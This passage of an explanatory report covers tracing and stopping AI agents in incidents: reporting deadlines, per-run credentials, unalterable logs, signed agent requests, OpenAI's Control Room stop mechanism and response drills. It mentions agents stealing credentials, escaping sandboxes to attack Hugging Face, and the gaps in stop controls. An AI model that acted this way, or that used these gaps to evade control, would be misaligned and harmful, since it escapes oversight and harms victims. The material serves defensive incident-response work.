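When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. If OpenAI's had started with the alert on 19 July, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 22 July and a 15-day limit on 3 August. If it had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected the alert to Hugging Face, each limit would have expired a day later. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. But if the period starts only when the developer discovers an incident, poor monitoring delays the report. In the Medicare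 case, the period would not have started for 54 days.

SB 53 requires developers to report incidents involving their own models, so an untraced incident may not be reported by any developer. Members of the public can also report incidents under the law, but a victim that suspects an AI system is not required to. Between 16 and 19 July, Hugging Face knew about the attack but did not know which developer's model was involved, and OpenAI had not yet realised that it had anything to report.

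Even a developer that knows its model was responsible for an incident may not have to report it. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. An agent that stole passwords without hurting anyone might not qualify. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's voluntary safety policy may define catastrophic risk differently from its legal framework, so OpenAI could treat an incident as serious under its own policy without being legally required to report it.

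A preliminary report could close part of this gap. A developer that thought there was a 30% chance its agents were responsible could send the times and indicators to the authorities, state its confidence, and correct the report later. Officials could compare the report with those from victims and perhaps find a match sooner. A false alarm at this stage would waste some staff time but not interrupt anyone's service.

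### Asking another country to stop a system

Attribution may lead to a developer in another country, as it did for Australia in the Medicare case. If that agent had still been active, Australian officials would have needed OpenAI or the US government to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act would let DHS investigate abroad where the law allows, but it has no procedure for a foreign government to request a shutdown.

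In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice proposed emergency preparedness agreements between countries. National AI safety authorities would commit to reporting incidents, agree on warning signs that require action, and prepare contingency plans together. The convention on nuclear accidents, adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, is a partial precedent. It requires a government to notify others promptly of an accident that could spread significant radiation across borders. But responders to an AI incident may not know which country the system is running in, whereas the location of a radioactive release is usually known.

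An agreement would therefore need different levels of request. A government with a weak suspicion could ask another to search for a list of addresses and times, but it would need much stronger evidence to ask the other to disconnect a data centre. A mistaken accusation between rivals could be dangerous in itself.

Countries would also have to agree on whose losses count. If a pause would cost one country $10,000 an hour and spare another an expected $120,000, the decision rule favours stopping, but the first country has little reason to stop if it counts only its own losses. It is more likely to agree in advance, when it doesn't yet know whether it will host the next system or suffer the harm.

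## Preparing systems so that they can be traced and stopped separately

Responders can stop one agent without stopping the others only if someone has already built a way to do it. If the retailer gave its agents separate keys only after the payment company called about the false refunds, the keys would show which agent sent any later refunds, but not which one sent the first forty.

The most useful preparations build on one another. A company has to know which runs exist before it can give each one its own credential, and a log is little help in tracing an action to a particular run if every entry carries the same credential.

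| Preparation | What it gives responders | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of running models and their owners | A list of possible sources and their relatives | Which system is acting, and whether stopping it would leave others like it |
| Separate credential for each run | A run's name on each request to a shared service | Which system is acting, and what else would stop with its credential |
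| Logs that agents cannot alter | A reliable record of actions | Which system is acting, and what access it left behind |
| Link from each outbound request to its run | A match between a victim's records and a run | Which system is acting |
| Stop control for each level | A way to halt one part at a time | Whether stopping it ends the harm, and what else stops |

### Listing what is running

An inventory lists every run in progress, with its checkpoint, the checkpoint's parent, the type of task, the credentials and shared services it uses, and an owner who can be reached by phone. When a victim reports an attack, responders can use it to rule out runs that were idle at the time. If one of the retailer's agents is certainly at fault and only eight were running during all forty refunds, the probability p that each of those eight is responsible rises from 5% to 12.5%.

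Knowing a checkpoint's parent helps responders stop an incident, because once they have identified one checkpoint, they also need to find related ones. OpenAI was still finding a related checkpoint nine days after it blocked ExploitGym.

Raftari proposes a fuller record for each evaluation, which the people responsible would sign before the run starts. It would also list the approved targets, tools and network routes, the time and computing budget, and the conditions for stopping. With this record, the staff who examined the port sweep of 27 June could have checked whether the run was approved to scan those machines.

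Inventories go out of date, so companies need to check them against a source that doesn't depend on staff filling in a form. The retailer can compare its list of agents with its monthly bill from the AI provider. OpenAI continually searches its research systems for models that somebody has started outside its central register, by accident or on purpose, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

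### A credential for each run

Raftari recommends credentials that are unique to each run, give as little access as possible, expire quickly and, where feasible, can't be copied out of the run. Their uniqueness helps with attribution, and the other properties limit what a thief can do. If a credential lasts an hour and an agent steals it at a random moment, the stolen copy works for half an hour on average.

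Separate credentials also make it cheaper to stop the wrong run, because only that run loses its access.

A credential shows which run received it, but another run may have used it. In July, agents posted stolen credentials where hundreds of others could read them. Investigators should therefore also check that the action appears in the log of the run that received the credential. Tying a credential to the machine that received it prevents a copy from working on any other machine.

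A company with thousands of runs has to issue credentials automatically. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, describes a draft submitted to the internet standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Under the draft, each agent would receive a digital document that names it by its organisation's domain followed by a path, like a file path. A developer could put the evaluation, the run and the agent's number in the path, so that a single log entry would identify all three. The draft is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed.

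The survey also explains that agents need issued identities because investigators can't rely on recognising them by their behaviour. An agent can act differently each time it gets the same prompt.

### Logs that agents cannot alter

Raftari wants logging systems and stop controls to run on accounts and machines that the agents under test cannot reach. Software outside the agent's sandbox can copy each action to separate storage as it happens, using an account that may add entries but not change or delete them. If the software also numbers the entries, investigators can see when some are missing.

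Recording who gave an agent its instructions helps because a misled agent and a faulty one need different remedies. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system in which each user signs every message to an agent with a secret key. The signature covers the user's identifier, the session's identifier, a fingerprint of the message, a random number and the time. The receiving software rejects a message if the signature doesn't match, if the time falls outside a set window (300 seconds by default), or if the message reuses a random number. The first valid message ties the session to one user, and the software rejects messages in that session from anyone else. An investigator can then check whether an apparent approval from the owner is real.

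This kind of signature is mainly useful inside a company. The software that checks it holds the same secret key as the user, so an outsider has to trust the company not to have forged the record. *VET Your Agent* (2025) addresses part of that problem with Web Proofs, which are cryptographic evidence that a particular online service gave a particular response to a particular request. The service doesn't have to change anything to support them. A developer could use Web Proofs to show a victim that the exchanges in its log are genuine.

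Logs may be incomplete even if every exchange in them is genuine. A developer can check for gaps by comparing its logs with its inventory of runs. If the inventory lists 1,000 runs and the logs cover only 960, the developer shouldn't tell a victim that its agents were uninvolved until somebody has accounted for the other 40. Anthropic's first review of its evaluations had a gap of this kind.

### Linking outbound requests to runs

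Many runs may reach the internet through the same gateway, so a victim sees one address for all of them. The gateway needs to record the time and destination of each request and the credential of the run that made it. If five runs contacted the victim's site in the minute of the attack, the developer can search these records to narrow thousands of runs to five. The gateway can also attach a random reference number to every outgoing request. If the victim logs the number, the developer can use it to find the exact run, but nobody else can learn anything from it.

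This fails when agents act from somewhere else, as they did in July when they used another company's sandbox. OpenAI could have recorded the connections to the sandbox, but it would have needed the sandbox's address from the victim to search for them.

### Signatures that a website can check

A reference number helps only after somebody has contacted the right developer. Website owners also want to know whose agent is visiting when its request arrives. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed that each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, should have an identifier that the people dealing with it could look up. Companies have since begun to use narrower identifiers, which show which service sent a request but not which individual agent.

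The method is called Web Bot Auth, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes it as a replacement for taking the sender's word. It uses a pair of keys. The service keeps the private key, which creates signatures, and publishes the public key, which can only check them. A signed visit works as follows:

1. The service publishes its public key at a standard location on its own website.
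2. When one of its agents requests a page, the service's software signs selected parts of the request with the private key.
3. The software attaches the signature to the request, together with a list of the parts it covers and the location of the public key.
4. The website, or a security company working for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the signed parts or used a different private key.
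5. The website decides what to do with the request.

The last step is separate because a site may not want a visitor even if its signature is valid. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* explains that the company's customers can allow, challenge, delay or block a verified request.

The technical details may still change. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier of the internet company Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026), is the current draft. It dates from 1 September and belongs to an IETF working group set up early this year. Google signs only some of its agents' requests and advises websites to keep relying mainly on older checks, such as network addresses (Search Engine Journal, *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*). Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October, but few carried a signature by the end of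 that month (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*).

### What a signature leaves unknown

A valid signature is good evidence that a request came from a service willing to identify itself, but an unsigned request doesn't identify its sender. Suppose a website owner thinks there is a 50% chance that an unsigned request came from a developer that signs a tenth of its agents' requests. The missing signature lowers that probability only to about 47%. If the developer signed 99% of them, the probability would fall to about 1%, provided that the agent was using the normal route. An agent that has escaped its sandbox may send requests through software that doesn't sign them. The agents that edited the German wiki and attacked Hugging Face were using routes their developer had not intended, so better signing of OpenAI's ordinary traffic might have made no difference.

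Agents can also appear under a person's identity. When agents used the credentials of Hugging Face users in July, a record of the account name would have pointed to the users. A similar problem arises without theft when an agent works inside its user's own browser. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, identifies itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. If so, Amazon's records would show a customer shopping even when an agent had made the choices.

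A valid signature can also mislead investigators. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent's identity, so the signature doesn't show that a language model took part. A thief who copied the private key could also sign requests as the agent, and the valid signature would make the victim unusually confident in blaming the wrong company.

### Blocking one user, and the privacy objection

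A website may block too many users even when an agent's signature is genuine. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how websites can see which service operates an agent but not which person is using it. If one of a service's 1,000 users uses an agent to test stolen passwords on a shop's website, the shop can block the whole service, but that also blocks the 999 users who did nothing wrong.

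A newer tool lets a website act on one account behind a shared agent. It uses what Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, calls a Hashed User ID. A hash is a code that is calculated from other data and is hard to turn back into that data. The website can block the code of the user causing trouble and continue to serve the other users.

A code that stays the same raises a privacy objection because it also lets the website follow that person from one visit to the next. If several websites receive the same code, they can combine their records, and one purchase under a real name would then identify the person on all of them. Hashing alone doesn't prevent this, because if the service calculates the code from only an email address, anyone with a list of addresses can calculate the same codes and look for matches.

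A service can reduce the risk by giving each website a different code for the same user, changing the codes regularly, and keeping the key to them secret. But then two victims can't tell from their own records whether the same user attacked them both. They would have to ask the service, which could compare the codes without telling either victim the user's name. This seems a reasonable compromise, although it gives the service a lot of power and is of little use if the service itself is at fault.

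*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a related arrangement for paid websites. An agent would carry a token linking it to its user's subscription without revealing the user's identity, and the agent's operator would sign the agent's description of itself. As with a signed request, this works only for agents whose operators cooperate.

### A stop control for each level

Responders need a control for every level at which they may want to stop something, and each control needs different information.

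| Level | How to stop it | What the control needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | End its process and close its sandbox | An identifier for each agent |
| Credential | Have every service reject it | A list of the services that accept it |
| Run | Refuse it any more output from a model | A run identifier on every request to a model |
| Type of task | Stop its active runs and block new launches | The type of task in the inventory |
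| Checkpoint or model family | Stop its runs and prevent anyone from loading the weights | The location of every copy and the parent of every checkpoint |
| Shared service | Close it to some runs or to all of them | A dependency map |

The retailer needs only the preparations in the first four rows because it doesn't have its own models. A large developer needs every preparation in the table, and OpenAI had to improvise some of them in July.

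OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced on 9 November 2026, that tracks every job in the company's research infrastructure that uses a model. Each new job must get from the system an identifier that links the job to an approved safety case. The job sends this identifier with every request for model output, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before answering. If a person or a monitor has ordered the job to stop, the software refuses the request, whichever model the job asks for. Other jobs that share the software can continue.

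The check is in the software that runs the models because OpenAI's researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI considers such code the wrong place for a critical safeguard. After a stop, even a job with faulty code, or one that an agent has taken over, can't get any more output from the models.

Control Room works on one job identifier at a time. To stop every run of ExploitGym, staff would also need to know which identifiers belonged to it and prevent anyone from obtaining new ones. The tools that OpenAI planned in August would fill this gap by letting staff halt evaluations by workload, agent or task type.

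### What the 35 seconds measures

OpenAI reports that Control Room halts a job's output within 35 seconds. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes the company's definition of this figure as the maximum time between Control Room receiving the order and the job being unable to progress further. The delay comes from a cache, a store of recent answers that lets the system handle many requests. Software that received permission a few seconds ago can presumably keep using it until the stored answer expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

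At the average rate that Hugging Face recovered in July, agents would take one or two more actions in 35 seconds. These actions usually cause a small part of the harm, but one action can steal a signing key.

The figure excludes the time before the order. In the September training run, a person was reviewing the alert after about 18 minutes, but the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. If the reviewer had used a working Control Room at once, the run would have stopped after about 19 minutes. If staff had taken the full 30 minutes that OpenAI now allows them after a severe alert, it would have stopped after about 46 minutes. Nearly all of the improvement would come from having a stop that works when somebody orders it, and very little would come from cutting the last 35 seconds to zero.

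It also leaves out what continues after the stop order. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that the job's own code keeps running and can keep requesting output, though it no longer receives any. A program that an agent has already started may therefore keep running, and any remaining access still works.

The figure also does not apply to customers. OpenAI has separate tools for withdrawing models from its public services, and Diario TI notes that the company gives no times for those.

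Control Room is designed to fail closed, meaning that if it breaks down or somebody disables it, models refuse every research request until it is working again. An agent therefore gains nothing by attacking it. But one fault in Control Room could halt all of OpenAI's research at once, including runs that have nothing to do with an incident. Failing closed is probably the right choice for research, where a pause mostly hurts the developer. A hospital that used an agent to monitor patients might reasonably want the agent to keep running if its control system failed.

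### A drill with three pass marks

A company can't tell whether its controls work together until it tries them in a drill. The drill needs a harmless stand-in for an incident, such as an agent on a closed test network that sends 60 messages an hour to a dummy server. The organisers know which run the agent belongs to but don't tell the responders. The drill separately tests whether the responders can trace the agent to its run, whether they can stop it, and whether stopping it disrupts other systems.

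| Part | What happens | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Responders receive what a victim would send: an address, some times and a file name. They do this ten times with different runs, and in two of the ten the source is outside the company | The right answer within 30 minutes in nine rounds out of ten |
| Stopping effect | Organisers name the run, and responders stop it. Organisers have hidden a second credential, a scheduled program and a second agent | At least 95% fewer messages in the next hour, and all three hidden items found |
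| Disruption | 100 unrelated test jobs use the same shared services during the stop | No more than two jobs fail, and the dependency map had listed both |

Naming the run before the second part allows the stop to be tested even if attribution failed. If the dummy server receives 12 messages in the hour after the stop instead of 60, s is 80% and the responders have failed, even though they stopped the right run.

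Each part of the test also needs its own mark because responders can pass one part with an action that fails another. Shutting down the entire test network would end the messages, a stopping effect of 100%, but it would also make all 100 unrelated jobs fail.

The two outside cases test whether responders blame their own systems too readily. Responders should also state how confident they are in each case. If they are right in only half of the cases where they said they were 90% confident, the company shouldn't use their estimates of p to decide on a real shutdown.

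Ten rounds are enough to identify a poor team but too few to rank good ones. A team that finds the right answer 95% of the time would pass the first part about 91% of the time, and a team that finds it 70% of the time would still pass about 15% of the time. Repeating the drill every few months makes a lucky pass less misleading. At least one drill should begin at night without warning, because a stop that depends on one engineer being awake may not work during a real incident.

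Raftari suggests other measures of containment that would suit a drill, including the time from an alert to an effective stop, the share of stops that were unnecessary, and the share of activity that the logs captured. OpenAI also has realistic cases it could use. Its November account of managing risk describes teams of its strongest models continuously trying to reach the internet or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. If the organisers didn't tell responders which runs these were, each attempt would also test whether responders could trace it.

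The retailer can run a small version of this drill in an evening. The owner has one of the twenty agents send a one-cent refund to the owner's own account, tells staff when the refund was sent, and asks them to find that agent and stop it while the other nineteen keep working.

### How prepared organisations are

In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American research organisation, held two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their response to an invented incident. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes a scenario in which a leading AI developer was losing control of a system and had little time to respond. IST concluded that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and upcoming models could do.

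Members of an IST working group believed that developers and researchers were absorbed in the technical details of losing control of an AI system, while policymakers had little idea what it meant. The exercises were also meant to test this belief, and IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that they confirmed a gap in knowledge and in how people saw the consequences. That gap would slow a real response, because an official who doesn't understand the difference between a run and a model can't judge a request to stop one of them.

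A discussion can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but not whether a stop control works. The 2026 incidents are stronger evidence for IST's conclusion about monitoring, because systems in actual use missed activity that took place.

Most organisations only use AI systems that others have developed, and many of their staff don't know how they would stop one. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 56% of respondents did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system because of a security incident, and 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding its AI systems. The respondents were people who audit, govern and secure computer systems, the professions that ISACA represents.

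In an advance release from ISACA (2026), 32% of respondents believed they could halt a system within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer. About four in five of those who gave a time thus expected to manage it within an hour. Only 43% of all respondents had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or to regulators.

The answers from Europe were slightly worse. ISACA found that 59% of respondents there did not know how fast their organisation could halt a system, and 21% thought it could do so within half an hour.

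These answers are beliefs, and the truth could be better or worse. An auditor may not know about a switch that the engineers use every week, and someone who answered "within 60 minutes" may never have tried to stop a system. The survey didn't ask what else would stop, so a respondent who would disconnect the whole company to stop one system could truthfully have given a short time.

### Exchanging indicators between companies

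A company's preparations don't help a victim that can't reach the company. Developers, hosting companies and the businesses that agents are likely to contact should exchange contact details for their on-call desks, including a telephone number and a named deputy, and test them every few months. For everybody else, a company can publish its security contact in security.txt, a file kept at a standard location on its website. Somebody has to read messages sent to that contact at all hours, as the Medicare case showed.

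The companies also need to agree on a format, so that the recipient's software can search for the indicators without anybody retyping them. Security teams already use one called STIX, which records each indicator's type, its value and the dates when somebody saw it. For AI incidents, it would help to also record whether the indicator belongs to the attacker or to another victim, since July's list would have included an innocent customer's application. The sender can use a colour code from the Traffic Light Protocol to show how widely the recipient may share the list.

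Some indicators, such as stolen credentials, are too sensitive to send directly. A victim can instead send a hash of the credential, and the developer can hash the credentials in its own logs and look for a match. This is safe for long random keys but not for network addresses. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so a computer can hash them all and find the one that matches.

The developer's reply also needs an agreed form, with a place to list the runs and dates searched. A target of one hour for a first answer, followed by a fuller search, would keep the developer from waiting to reply until its investigation is complete.

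A system like this might have shortened the July incident. If Hugging Face had sent developers the account names, server names and hashes it already had when it published its notice, OpenAI could have started searching up to four days before it made the connection, and before agents broke into its own systems again. By sending the list to every large developer, Hugging Face would not have had to guess which one was responsible.

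Sharing a list of indicators widely produces false matches. If a list has 200 indicators and each has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing innocently in a developer's logs, the chance of at least one false match is about 18%. If ten uninvolved developers search their logs, about two will find a match. A developer that finds a single match should compare times and other details with the victim before stopping a run or telling anyone it has found the source.
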